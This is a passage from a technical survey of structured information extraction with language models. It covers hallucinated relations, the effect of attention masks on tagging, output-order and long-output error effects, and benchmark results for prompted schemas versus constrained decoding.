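The figures for invented subjects and objects depend heavily on the verification method. A plain text search for each name gave a subject hallucination rate of 65.2% for Gemini on the Volvo report with the handwritten ontology. Most of these were false alarms, since Gemini had often replaced a pronoun or an implied subject with the company's name. Wesslund and colleagues therefore asked a second language model whether the chunk referred to each entity whose name the search didn't find. This reduced the measured rate to 1.6%. They checked only ten of the second model's decisions by hand, and although all ten were right, that is too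 few to rule out a substantial error rate.

### Relations recalled instead of read

Some invented triples probably come from what the model learned in training. One Text2KGBench sentence states only that *American Born Chinese* is a graphic novel by Gene Luen Yang, and Vicuna added that the story takes place in San Francisco. Searching the source text for each name in a triple catches this error, but it misses a recalled relation between two names that both occur in the text.

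Researchers can test whether a model relies on the names in a sentence by changing them. In *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of people and organizations in TACRED, a dataset of news and web text, with names of the same type from Wikipedia. The wording around the names stayed the same, so the correct relation did too. The F1 scores of two leading models fell, LUKE's from 72.7 to 45.0 and IRE's from 74.6 to 49.3.

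Both models are encoders, so decoders aren't the only models that rely on names. The drop overstates the problem in ordinary use, because the program kept trying other names, up to 200 times, until the model gave a wrong answer. When the names were hidden and only their types were shown, LUKE was hardly affected by the replacements, but its F1 on the original data fell to 44.9. A method that compares the model's answer with the answer it gives from the names alone worked better and kept LUKE's F1 at 61.7 after the replacements.

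The evidence for decoders is less direct. Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues wrote 174 sentences about made-up facts, such as John Doe starring in "The Fake Movie". Vicuna's subject hallucination rate was 7% on these sentences and 17% on sentences from Wikipedia, which fits the idea that it had recalled some of the subjects. But the made-up sentences may also have been simpler, and a second model, Alpaca-LoRA, invented more objects on them than on the Wikipedia sentences. *MemoReason* (2026) reports that large language models answer questions about a document less accurately when its entities are replaced, though this is a different task from choosing relations.

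A reader may not be able to tell whether a model recalled a relation or inferred it from the text. One sentence in Ming and colleagues' data reads "Olanzapine was associated with more discontinuation due to weight gain or metabolic effects." GPT-5 answered that olanzapine causes weight gain, but the annotators had marked the pair as unrelated. GPT-5 may have recalled this well-known side effect, or it could have inferred it from the sentence. Replacing "olanzapine" with an invented drug name would help distinguish the two explanations.

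## Reading and writing from left to right

Decoder models work from left to right in two ways. When they read, each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. When they write, they produce the answer one token at a time. Explanations of why decoders struggle with extraction often run the two together, but a model can have either property without the other:

| | Scores the input | Writes the answer |
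|---|---|---|
| **Reads in both directions** | BERT, GLiNER | UIE, mT5 |
| **Reads to the left only** | Llama with a scoring layer | ChatGPT, Llama with a prompt |

UIE and mT5 read the text with an encoder and write the answer with a decoder. A developer can also add a small scoring layer to Llama so that it tags the input as BERT does, but it still can't use the text to the right of the token it is tagging.

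### When a word's type depends on what follows

"Paris Hilton arrived on Monday" and "Paris celebrated on Monday" both start with "Paris", which is part of a person's name in the first sentence and a city in the second. A left-only model has no words to the left of "Paris" in either sentence, so it computes the same vector for it both times. A layer that scores this vector has to give "Paris" the same label in both sentences and will get at least one wrong, no matter how much it is trained.

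A model that writes its answer is better placed to choose between PER and LOC because it can use both "Paris" and "Hilton". But the stored vector for "Paris" still contains nothing about "Hilton", so the model has to combine them while writing.

Dukić and Šnajder (2024), in *Looking Right is Sometimes Right*, measured how much the restriction costs. Attention computes a score for every pair of tokens and converts each token's scores into weights that add up to 1:

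softmax((QKᵀ + M) / √d) V

QKᵀ holds the pair scores, d is the length of the vectors being compared, and V holds the content to mix in. The mask M adds −∞ to a pair's score if the second token comes later in the text, which makes that pair's weight zero, and adds 0 otherwise. Removing the mask means replacing every −∞ with 0.

Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B have 32 layers, and each layer can keep or lose its mask, which gives more than four billion combinations. Dukić and Šnajder divided the layers into four groups of eight and tried all 16 combinations of masked and unmasked groups. They fine-tuned the models as taggers on four tasks: entity recognition, finding the aspects of a restaurant that a review praises or criticizes, finding words that signal events, and chunking, which divides a sentence into short phrases. For comparison, they also fine-tuned both models to write their answers. The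 table gives F1 scores on the test sets, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Model | Tagger, mask kept | Tagger, no mask | Tagger, best combination | Writes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | Llama2 | 74.4 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 77.1 |
| Entities | Mistral | 75.6 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 88.7 |
| Review aspects | Llama2 | 48.2 | 40.2 | 54.6 | 60.8 |
| Review aspects | Mistral | 55.3 | 64.1 | 65.9 | 73.3 |
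| Event words | Llama2 | 57.4 | 58.4 | 61.6 | 34.7 |
| Event words | Mistral | 58.4 | 62.6 | 63.9 | 46.1 |
| Chunking | Llama2 | 86.4 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 81.8 |
| Chunking | Mistral | 87.2 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 86.0 |

The mask lowers a tagger's score by about 17 points on entity recognition and by much less on event words and chunking. The "best combination" column slightly overstates the method's performance because it shows the highest of 16 test scores. But scores on the validation data ranked the combinations in much the same order, so a developer could find a good one without using the test set.

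Dukić and Šnajder connect the gains to grammar. They found that the share of grammatical links around labelled spans that point to the right is 59% for entities, 52% for chunks, 41% for event words and 40% for review aspects. This fits Llama2's results, since it gained most on entities and lost eight points on review aspects when every layer could use text to the right. It doesn't fit Mistral's results, since Mistral gained almost nine points on review aspects.

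Writing the answer made up for part of the handicap on entities and review aspects. Mistral scored 13 points higher on entities when it wrote its answers than when it tagged with the mask in place. The advantage on review aspects may be partly due to longer training, since the writing models had ten passes through that data and the taggers had five. On event words and chunking, writing scored lower than even the masked tagger. One possible reason is the step that matched written spans to the input, which treated an answer as empty if none of its spans matched.

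Later work from the same group is more favourable to writing. In *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling*, Dukić, Glavaš and Šnajder (2025) trained decoders on prompts with worked examples and restricted the form of the response. They conclude that having the model respond in text is important for good labelling. Long prompts hurt performance, but leaving out the instruction, which the fine-tuned models hardly needed, reduced the damage.

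### Repeating the text

A developer can also let a decoder use the words that follow a token, without changing the model, by giving it the text twice. In "Paris Hilton arrived. Paris Hilton arrived." the second "Paris" comes after the first "Hilton", so its vector can take the surname into account. The scoring layer uses only the vectors from the last copy. Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, fine-tuned seven decoders this way on four tagging tasks, including entity recognition on CoNLL-2003. F1 scores for four of the seven decoders, averaged over the tasks, appear below.

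| Model | Text repeated | Mask removed in the middle layers | Mask removed everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 79.7 | 76.6 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 79.7 | 78.9 |
| Gemma2-9B | 82.6 | 82.5 | 82.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 83.8 | 83.4 | 83.3 |

Repetition clearly helped the Qwen models more than removing the mask did. For Gemma2-9B and Mistral-7B, the differences are within the margin of error. The first repetition brought the largest gain, and scores mostly levelled off after two or four. Repeating the text more than once gave the best score in 24 of the 28 model-dataset pairs, although this method had three chances at the best score (two, four or eight repetitions) and each of the others had only one.

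The encoder RoBERTa averaged 78.5 in the same study, below all seven decoders when their input was repeated, but it has only 0.35 billion parameters. On CoNLL-2003 alone it scored 92.6, ahead of Qwen3-1.7B (91.6) and Qwen3-4B (92.3) but behind Mistral-7B (93.8). When Kukić and colleagues cut a Qwen3 model down to RoBERTa's size and repeated its input, the two performed about equally well.

Longer inputs take more computing time. Kukić and colleagues saved some of that time by taking the vectors from an intermediate layer. With two repetitions and only the first three quarters of Mistral's layers, tagging was about as fast as with the unmodified model and about as accurate as with all the layers.

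Inline tagging has a similar effect. Each copied word comes after the whole original sentence, so its vector can draw on everything in that sentence. This may be one reason inline formats did slightly better than lists in Zhan and colleagues' comparison of output formats.

### Encoders and decoders trained on the same data

Llama and RoBERTa differ in size, training text and training method as well as in attention mask, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reading direction. Several teams have therefore trained matched pairs of models from scratch, one to predict the next token from the text to its left, as decoders do, and the other to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides, as encoders do.

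Dukić and Šnajder trained a small encoder and decoder with 68 million parameters on a collection of books. The encoder outperformed the decoder on every task except identifying event words, and removing the decoder's mask during fine-tuning didn't help. They conclude that removing the mask helps only in large models.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained much larger models on 100 billion tokens of web text. They removed the mask from every model for fine-tuning, so all of them could read in both directions when tested. "Entities" in the table is the average F1 on three entity recognition datasets. "Questions" is the average on three datasets where the model must mark the answer to a question in a passage.

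| Parameters | Entities, next-token training | Entities, hidden-token training | Questions, next-token training | Questions, hidden-token training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 million | 92.2 | 92.1 | 39.3 | 49.4 |
| 610 million | 92.7 | 92.2 | 42.1 | 62.8 |
| 1 billion | 92.5 | 92.5 | 44.5 | 70.3 |

Entity recognition scores were almost the same whether a model had learned to read in both directions from the start or only during fine-tuning. The next-token models also learned faster. After 2,000 steps of pre-training, the 610-million-parameter version scored 89.5 on entities, while the model trained in both directions from the start scored 86.8. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that recognizing a name depends less on the wider context than the other tasks do. These results are compatible with the large losses that Dukić and Šnajder measured, because their masked taggers had no access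 to the words to the right, even during the test.

The results on question answering are very different, although that task also involves marking a span. Much of the gap comes from one dataset, ReCoRD, where the larger next-token model scored 4.9 and its counterpart 56.0. But the next-token model was also nine points behind on SQuAD, a standard test of this kind. Extraction with labels that the user supplies as text may be more like question answering than ordinary tagging, since the model has to relate a description to a passage. If so, results on entity recognition with four fixed types understate the value of two-way training.

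The Ettin models form the largest matched set. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of encoders and decoders with 17 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 2 trillion tokens, using the same data and design. They tested the models on classification, retrieval and text generation, but not on labeling individual words. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the encoder with 400 million parameters scored 91.3 and the decoder with 1 billion scored 89.9. The decoder did much better on generation.

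The two studies have conflicting results on whether a decoder can catch up through further training on hidden tokens. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' experiments, this training closed the gap on questions. But the 400-million-parameter Ettin decoder's MNLI score fell slightly, from 88.2 to 87.6, after 50 billion tokens of it. Weller and colleagues think the other team's result comes from using less pre-training, since next-token models learn faster at first. Neither study shows whether the training would help with entity recognition, where the next-token models had no gap to close.

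### Putting a set in order

The entities in a text form a set, so an answer that lists London before Turing is as good as one that lists Turing first. But a decoder has to output them in some order, and there are six possible orders for three entities and more than 3.6 million for ten.

A generative model computes the probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Suppose a model always extracts Turing and London from a sentence, but is equally likely to list either first. Each of the two possible lists then has a probability of 0.5, even though the probability of extracting both entities is 1. The probability of one list is therefore a poor measure of confidence unless we sum the probabilities of all possible orders. An encoder that scores each span separately doesn't have this problem.

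Order also matters in training. Next-token training penalizes a model for giving a low probability to any token in the target answer, so if the answer starts with Turing, the model is penalized for giving London a higher probability. A developer can avoid random penalties by always listing entities in the order of the text. However, if a model has only been trained on lists in text order, it has had no examples of returning to a skipped entity, so if it writes London first, it will probably leave Turing out.

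The order of the fields within a record matters for a similar reason. If the type comes first, a model that has written "LOC" then has to give a location, even if the sentence contains none. If the text comes first, the model can choose the type after writing the span, but it then has to label that span. In a triple, a model that has written "London" and "born in" has to fill the third place, and the only other name in the sentence is Turing, which would reverse the relation.

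Lists can also end too early. After each entity, the model writes either a comma or a closing bracket, and a bracket written too early leaves out the remaining entities. If a model wrongly closes the list 2% of the time after each entity, about a third of lists of 20 entities will be incomplete.

Ding and colleagues' experiments with Flan-T5 suggest that stopping early causes few omissions in short texts. Requiring the model to write out the whole sentence and tag every word kept it from stopping after the first few entities, but omissions hardly fell. This result may not hold for documents with dozens of triples, where a model has many more chances to stop too soon.

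### How errors add up over a long output

Some mistakes spoil one record, while others spoil the whole output. A missing quotation mark can make a JSON file unreadable even if every entity in it is correct. Suppose a model makes one such fatal error per 10,000 tokens on average, and the errors are independent. The chance that an output of N tokens has none is 0.9999ᴺ:

| Length of output | Chance of no fatal error |
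|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 90% |
| 5,000 tokens | 61% |
| 10,000 tokens | 37% |
| 25,000 tokens | 8% |

To get 25,000 tokens right 90% of the time, the model could make only about one fatal error per 237,000 tokens.

Splitting the work into 25 outputs of 1,000 tokens leaves the chance that all of them are error-free at 8%. But on average only two or three will fail, and the developer can rerun those instead of starting over. Splitting can cause problems in relation extraction, because the two entities may end up in different pieces.

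Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that has written 50 correct records has a good pattern to continue, and a text full of quotation marks is harder than most. If fatal errors cluster in a few difficult texts, more outputs will be clean than the formula predicts for the same average error rate. The formula also doesn't account for errors becoming more common as the output grows, which would make long outputs worse than predicted. Measured failure rates are therefore more useful than this calculation for choosing a length.

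An encoder scores all the spans in a passage together. Unlike a missing quotation mark in generated output, a wrong score for one span doesn't make the others unreadable.

### Training on correct answers only

During training, a decoder predicts each token of the target answer from the correct tokens before it, but in use it predicts from the tokens it has already generated. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If a model labels "heads" as an entity in "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", it has to continue from an entity list that contains a verb, which probably never happened in training. Its next prediction may then be worse than it would have been without the error.

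Lu and colleagues tried to counter this when they fine-tuned UIE by inserting false starts into some of the target answers. For a sentence that mentions no facility, the target might contain a record of type "facility" with a special empty value. The model could then learn to reject a record it had begun instead of filling it with whatever name was available.

Exposure bias can only do harm after a model makes its first mistake, so it should matter less for fine-tuned models on short texts. Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuned LLaMA invented no entities or labels, so there is little sign that its errors built on each other. The risk is probably greater on unfamiliar kinds of text, where first mistakes are more common. A researcher could measure the effect directly by giving a model the beginning of an answer, once correct and once with a planted error, and comparing the entities it adds.

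The chain of dependence also has an advantage. A decoder can use the entities it has already written to avoid duplicates or choose a consistent type for the next mention, while a tagger that scores each word separately can't. Dukić and Šnajder cite a 2022 system by Liu and colleagues that builds its answer step by step and scored 94.1 on CoNLL-2003, higher than any of their own taggers.

### Extraction without free generation

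The taggers built on Llama and Mistral keep what the models learned from next-token training but do not generate text. Their scoring layer can only assign the labels it was trained on, so users can't request a new label by describing it in words.

*Cuckoo* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps that flexibility by turning next-token prediction into an extraction task. Language models learn to predict the next tokens in a text. When those tokens already occur earlier in the text, a model can learn to tag them there instead of writing them. In one example, a user asks for a letter introducing Jeff Bezos to a customer, and the reply starts "The CEO of Amazon,". Where a language model would learn to write "Jeff Bezos" next, Cuckoo learns to tag the name in the user's request, with B for "Jeff", I for "Bezos" and O for every other word.

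To extract information from a text, the user adds an unfinished sentence to it. When "The date mentioned is" follows a news item about the European Commission, Cuckoo tags "Thursday". It can only tag words already in the text, so it can't invent a span.

Only about 4% of the tokens in the training text served as targets, but such text is nearly unlimited. Peng and colleagues collected 100 million examples from web pages and 2.6 million from conversations between users and chatbots, while NuNER, a set of entity labels written by ChatGPT, has 4.4 million. They also included spans that did not occur earlier in the text, for which the correct answer was to tag nothing. They trained RoBERTa on their examples, so Cuckoo reads in both directions.

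They compared it with OPT, a decoder of about the same size, which they trained on the same text to write the next tokens. The table gives F1 scores after fine-tuning on five examples per entity or relation type or, for question answering, on 32 examples.

| Model | Entities | Relations | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuckoo | 66.3 | 70.6 | 65.3 |
| OPT, same training text | 50.6 | 46.4 | 41.5 |
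| RoBERTa without the extra training | 46.8 | 18.2 | 29.9 |
| Trained on NuNER | 66.0 | 64.4 | 50.6 |
| Trained on other question datasets | 65.8 | 66.8 | 66.9 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that a small model learns extraction more efficiently if it doesn't also have to learn to write. But OPT and Cuckoo also differ in reading direction, and the left-only mask alone lowered the entity scores of Dukić and Šnajder's taggers by 17 points. Separating the two effects would require a model that reads in both directions and writes its answers, trained on the same data.

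Cuckoo's advantage over NuNER is clear for relations and questions but tiny for entities, even though Cuckoo had more than 20 times as many training examples. Cuckoo also depends on fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning examples, it scored only 19.0 on entities and 41.8 on relations. A version trained with added extraction datasets reached 31.4 and 57.9.

Cuckoo processed about 167 texts per second, while an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA that wrote its answers processed fewer than three. Much of this difference comes from LLaMA being more than 20 times larger. Like many prompted decoders, Cuckoo needs a separate request for each label, so a long label set slows it down.

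Restricting the output to the input also doesn't ensure that a model follows instructions. Peng and colleagues asked Cuckoo for the longest acceptable answer to a question and then for the shortest, after fine-tuning it on a few examples of both. It got both right only 11.7% of the time, compared with 19.0% for the version with added extraction data.

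## Following a schema by prompt and by constrained decoding

A developer can put a schema in the prompt, but the model may or may not follow it. The developer can also pass the schema to the program that runs the model, which then blocks every token that would break the schema. This second method is called constrained decoding, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer a version of it under names such as "structured outputs". It prevents most structural errors, but it does little to make the content of an answer more accurate and sometimes makes it less so.

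Developers usually write schemas in a notation called JSON Schema. For the biographies mentioned earlier, one might look like this:

```
{"type": "object",
 "required": ["name", "place_of_birth", "year_of_birth"],
 "properties": {
   "name":           {"type": "string"},
   "place_of_birth": {"type": "string"},
   "year_of_birth":  {"type": "integer"}}}
```

An answer is valid if it parses as JSON and follows these rules. For example, "Turing", "Paris" and 7 in the three fields would be valid.

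### The schema as part of the prompt

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 35 PDF documents of five kinds, with one schema for each kind. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The prompt contained the schema and an instruction to return only valid JSON. The models returned valid output in 107 of 210 attempts. In the last column of the table, invalid outputs count as having no correct fields.

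| Documents | Fields in schema | Levels of nesting | Tokens in correct answer | Valid outputs | Fields correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 12 | 6 | 3,416 | 27 of 30 | 12.5% |
| Credit agreements | 13 | 3 | 883 | 40 of 60 | 56.3% |
| Research papers | 16 | 5 | 25,366 | 14 of 36 | 20.8% |
| Résumés | 31 | 4 | 3,222 | 26 of 42 | 18.4% |
| Financial filings | 369 | 4 | 24,418 | 0 of 42 | 0% |

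Nesting did little harm to validity. The sports schema is the most deeply nested and had the highest share of valid outputs. The research schema has almost as few fields as the sports schema, but it includes the reference list, and the correct answer for one survey article is 91,000 tokens long. As calculated earlier, long outputs give a model more chances to make a fatal error.

The financial filings require long answers and also have a very large schema, so we can't tell from them which of the two caused the failures. The paper also gives two lengths for these answers, about 24,400 tokens in one table and 2,900 in another. The higher figure is more plausible because the average filing has about 1,300 values, and 2,900 tokens would leave only about two tokens for each value and its field name.

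Many of the 103 failures had nothing to do with misreading. In 20 cases, Anthropic's 100-page limit on PDFs kept the Claude models from opening the credit agreements, while every other model returned valid output for all ten agreements. In 31 cases, the output had a comma before a closing bracket, as in `{"name": "Turing",}`, which strict JSON doesn't allow but a more tolerant parser would have accepted. Twenty of these outputs were for financial filings, so the score of 0 of 42 on those filings may understate how close the models came. Another 41 responses contained no usable output, nine were cut off, and two requests were too long for the model.

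In the valid outputs, 72.9% of the fields were correct. Ferguson and colleagues point out that this figure comes from the easier documents, and it also depends on what counts as a field. The 107 valid outputs cover 1,874 schema fields, and the models got 844 right, which would be 45%. The paper must therefore use a smaller total, presumably because it scores a whole list as one field. That would also explain the sports results, where one scoring decision about a list of athletes can outweigh many correct names and times.

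Very small models can fail in a simpler way, by repeating the structure of the schema instead of filling it in. Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026), in *VAREX*, tested 20 models on government forms and found this failure in some models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. It lowered their scores by 45 to 65 percentage points. Fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter model for extraction raised its score by 81 points, so small models can learn to follow a schema.

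The notation matters less for large models. *LitXBench* (2026), a test of extracting experiments from scientific papers, compared JSON and program code as output formats. For each of six models, the F1 scores for the two formats differed by at most 0.04. But the models needed more attempts with JSON (2.0 to 3.6 on average) than with code (1.5 to 2.6).

### Results with newer models

Newer models have since replaced all six that Ferguson and colleagues tested. For an unrelated benchmark also called *ExtractBench*, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) tested models available in July 2026 on 370 business documents with 67 schemas. They work for LlamaIndex, which sells the system that ranked first.

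In a single request per document, GPT-5.5 reached an F1 of 88.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 79.8, while the three Claude models scored only about 30. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why, but they score a document as zero if the provider rejects the request. Claude Opus 4.8 also scored 87.1 when it ran as a coding agent, which can write and run programs. The low scores therefore probably reflect how the requests were handled more than how well Claude reads.

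Large schemas still caused failures. On 35 documents with schemas of more than 150 fields, Gemini 3.5 Flash returned nothing, even for a wage statement with 152 fields. GPT-5.5 as a coding agent completed all 35 and scored 90.3. Qwen3.6-35B, an open model that the researchers ran themselves with constrained decoding, also completed all 35 and scored 87.8. Constrained decoding can therefore handle schemas of this size, though a particular provider's service may not.

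The other persistent problem was incomplete lists. On documents of more than 50 pages, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a precision of 83.7 but a recall of only 26.5. A schema can't catch missing records, because a list of 50 holdings is as valid as a list of 3,000. On longer documents, averaging 358 pages, micro1 likewise found that systems differed mainly in whether they could finish the task.

Coding agents do better on long lists because they can write a script that reads a table row by row. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents in November 2026 on 100 artificial documents that LlamaIndex had designed to be difficult. Claude Opus 5.5 extracted 61% of the documents without error, and GPT-6 Astra 59%. Their average F1 scores were much higher, at 93.1 and 96.3 respectively.

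A common cause of the remaining errors was a rule stated elsewhere in the document. One hotel report defines any company booking for 11 or more clients as business, whatever form the company used. A reader who overlooks this rule would label a company's booking for 30 clients "gift" because that was the name of the form. The same oversight would make 27 of the document's 168 fields wrong, but all 27 answers would still be valid under the schema.

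### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding changes what happens between computing the token probabilities and picking a token:

1. **Compile the schema.** Before the model starts, a program converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which characters may come next at each point in the answer.
2. **Mask the tokens.** At each step, the program sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero. If the label set is PER and LOC and the model has just written `"type": "`, it may continue with "PER" or "LOC", or with a shorter token such as "P" or "LO". "CITY" is blocked.
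3. **Renormalize.** The remaining probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the program divides each of them by their sum.
4. **Pick a token and update.** The model continues from the chosen token, and the program moves to the next point in the grammar. After "LO", only "C" can follow.

If A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token t is

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), with the sum over all tokens u in A

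The mask prevents invented labels and misplaced commas. LogitMatch, described earlier, uses the same technique to restrict quotes to the input text. An output can still be invalid if it reaches the length limit before the model writes the last bracket, which Semin and colleagues saw when models got stuck in a loop.

The extra computation need not take long. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) compared two widely used programs, XGrammar and Outlines. XGrammar compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed most models by less than 4%. Outlines took several seconds per schema on average and up to 19.5 seconds, and it slowed most models by 9 to 13%.

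### How the mask changes the answer

Suppose a model has to choose a type for "sushi" in a sentence about a trip to Tokyo. It gives "none" a probability of 0.7, LOC 0.2 and ORG 0.1. If the schema allows only LOC and ORG, the mask removes "none", and LOC rises to 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67. The most likely answer is now that sushi is a location, because the schema has no option for "none".

The new probability is misleading too. A developer who treats 0.67 as the model's confidence would think the label is fairly reliable, although the model originally gave it 0.2. If the developer runs the model locally, the program can log how much probability the mask removes. Removing 0.7 at a label is a good reason to have a person check the record.

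A mask can also distort the choice between allowed labels, because it only checks whether a token can lead to a valid answer, not how likely it is to do so. Suppose the allowed labels are "organism" and "location", but the model would like to write "organization":

| First token | Probability | What the model would write next | Share of all answers that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| "organ" | 0.6 | "ization" 90%, "ism" 10% | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
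| "location" | 0.4 | closing quotation mark 90%, "s" 10% | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |

Both tokens can begin an allowed label, so the mask leaves their probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. If the model picks "organ", the mask then blocks "ization" and the answer becomes "organism". This happens 60% of the time, or every time if the program always takes the most likely token. Without the mask, "organism" would make up only 0.06 / 0.42, or 14%, of the model's valid answers.

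A developer could get the correct proportions by letting the model write without constraints and discarding invalid answers. On average, this takes 2.4 attempts in this example, and would take a thousand if only one answer in a thousand were valid. Park and colleagues described this distortion in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024).

The harm the mask does in practice depends on how often the model would otherwise write something the schema forbids. It does almost no harm when the model would have written valid JSON anyway. Putting the schema in the prompt as well as in the mask should therefore help, since it makes the model more likely to choose an allowed label without the mask's intervention.

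### Required fields

The biography schema above has the same flaw as the label set without "none". "Turing was born in London" gives no year of birth, but the schema requires an integer. With the schema only in the prompt, the model can write `null`, JSON's symbol for an empty value, and the validator will report an error. With constrained decoding, the mask blocks `null` and the model has to write digits, such as 1912, which it may have learned in training. Any year passes validation, so the validator won't detect that the source text doesn't give one.

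The remedy is to allow an empty value by changing the type to `["integer", "null"]`. If the field is still required, the model has to choose between a year and `null`. For labels, the equivalent is a "none" option. Lists should be allowed to be empty, because a schema that requires at least one entity forces the model to produce one even when the text has none.

The schema should also explain what an empty value means. For the scanned forms that Zhang and colleagues used in July, a model couldn't guess from the word "checkbox" that an unmarked box counts as `false` if its page is in the file and as `null` if the page is missing.

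Allowing `null` doesn't ensure that a model will use it. Zhang and colleagues told the models to use `null` for fields not present in the document, but report that the typical error on densely printed forms was still to invent values for blank fields. Such forms contain many dates and amounts in the same format, so a model can nearly always find a plausible value for an empty field.

### Tests with enforced schemas

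Ferguson and colleagues repeated all 210 extractions with the providers' structured output modes. Valid outputs fell from 107 to 77 (51% to 37%), even though these modes are supposed to guarantee validity. Most of the drop came from the résumé schema, which all three providers refused and which had produced 26 valid outputs when it was only in the prompt. Each provider supports only part of the JSON Schema notation, and Anthropic and Google also reject schemas that they consider too complex.

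Results were mixed for the schemas that the providers accepted. The table shows the percentage of correct fields, again counting invalid outputs as zero.

| Model | Credit agreements, prompt | Credit agreements, enforced | Research papers, prompt | Research papers, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4 | 83.8 | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.6 | 88.5 | 5.2 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8 | 83.1 | 6.2 | 51.0 |
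| GPT-5 | 86.9 | 70.0 | 0 | 32.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 49.0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 |

On research papers, the GPT models gained a great deal and the Claude models lost everything, since they only produced valid output for the sports schema in this mode. The average of the six rises from 20.8% to 24.5%. (The paper prints a total of 14.7%, which doesn't match its own rows.)

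Ferguson and colleagues emphasize GPT-5's drop on credit agreements and suggest that keeping to the grammar may compete with the model's attention to the document. But the mask acts on the probabilities after the network has computed them, so it doesn't use the network's capacity. The drop is also only 22 fields, about as many as would be lost if two documents failed.

Chavan's study of small models had much more favourable results. It tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or calling a function with the right arguments. With either program, every model produced valid output on all 14 tasks. Without one, the share of valid outputs ranged from 78.6% to 100%, so each model gained at most three tasks.

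The mask removed some content errors along with the invalid outputs. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text ("4.98") where the schema required a number. With the mask, they wrote 4.98 as a number, and their score on that task rose from 0 to 1.

Other errors remained in output that fit the schema. One task required both a web search and an email, and Qwen3-0.6B only ever requested the search. This was valid because the schema required at least one function call, not both. Llama-3.2-1B requested both, but the text of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still got full marks because Chavan's scoring checked only whether the email had a body.

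Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found that enforcing a schema clearly reduced accuracy. In the main experiment, three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters were given short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. Enforcing a schema that allowed only the answer raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The drop was largest in arithmetic, where accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3%. One of the three models, SmolLM2, improved because it was very bad at writing JSON unaided.

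In another of Ray's experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 requests for meetings into calendar entries. The output was valid every time, whether or not the schema was enforced. But the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with enforcement. In one case the model entered a 30-minute meeting as 180 minutes.

Ray presents this as the most realistic test, but all 104 wrong entries had a wrong duration, and 102 had no other error. The model still got the dates, times and names right. This looks more like a specific problem with how this model wrote the duration under the mask than a general loss of ability. Ray doesn't identify a cause.

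*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on extraction itself. With the schema only in the prompt, GPT-5.4 produced valid output for 99.9% of 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, but only 82.5% of its values were correct. The scoring is strict, so "United States" counts as wrong if the expected answer is "American". Real errors can also be easy to miss. In one meeting transcript, the target market was people aged 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35".

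Singh and colleagues tested schema enforcement on only three models and 115 meeting transcripts. With enforcement, the share of correct values rose from 23.7% to 27.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 19.0% to 21.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 18.0% to 17.3% for GPT-5.4. Semin and colleagues found similarly small changes in entity recognition, where an enforced schema lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 74.1 to 72.8 and raised Llama-3.3-70B's from 81.7 to 82.0.

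### Why the results differ

The share of answers that are both valid and correct equals the share that are valid multiplied by the share of valid answers that are correct. Enforcing the schema can raise one of these two shares and lower the other. The table lists them separately for the tests by Singh and colleagues and by Ray, as calculated from their published figures. Singh and colleagues scored the correctness of individual values, so the shares for their tests are approximate.

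| Test | Valid, prompt | Valid, enforced | Correct if valid, prompt | Correct if valid, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 96% | 28% | 28% |
| Meetings, Gemini 3 Flash | 77% | 87% | 25% | 24% |
| Meetings, GPT-5.4 | 87% | 81% | 21% | 21% |
| Short problems, three small models | 62% | 100% | 20% | 11% |
| Short problems, Qwen2.5-3B | 83% | 99% | 47% | 24% |
| Calendar, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 100% | 92% | 48% |

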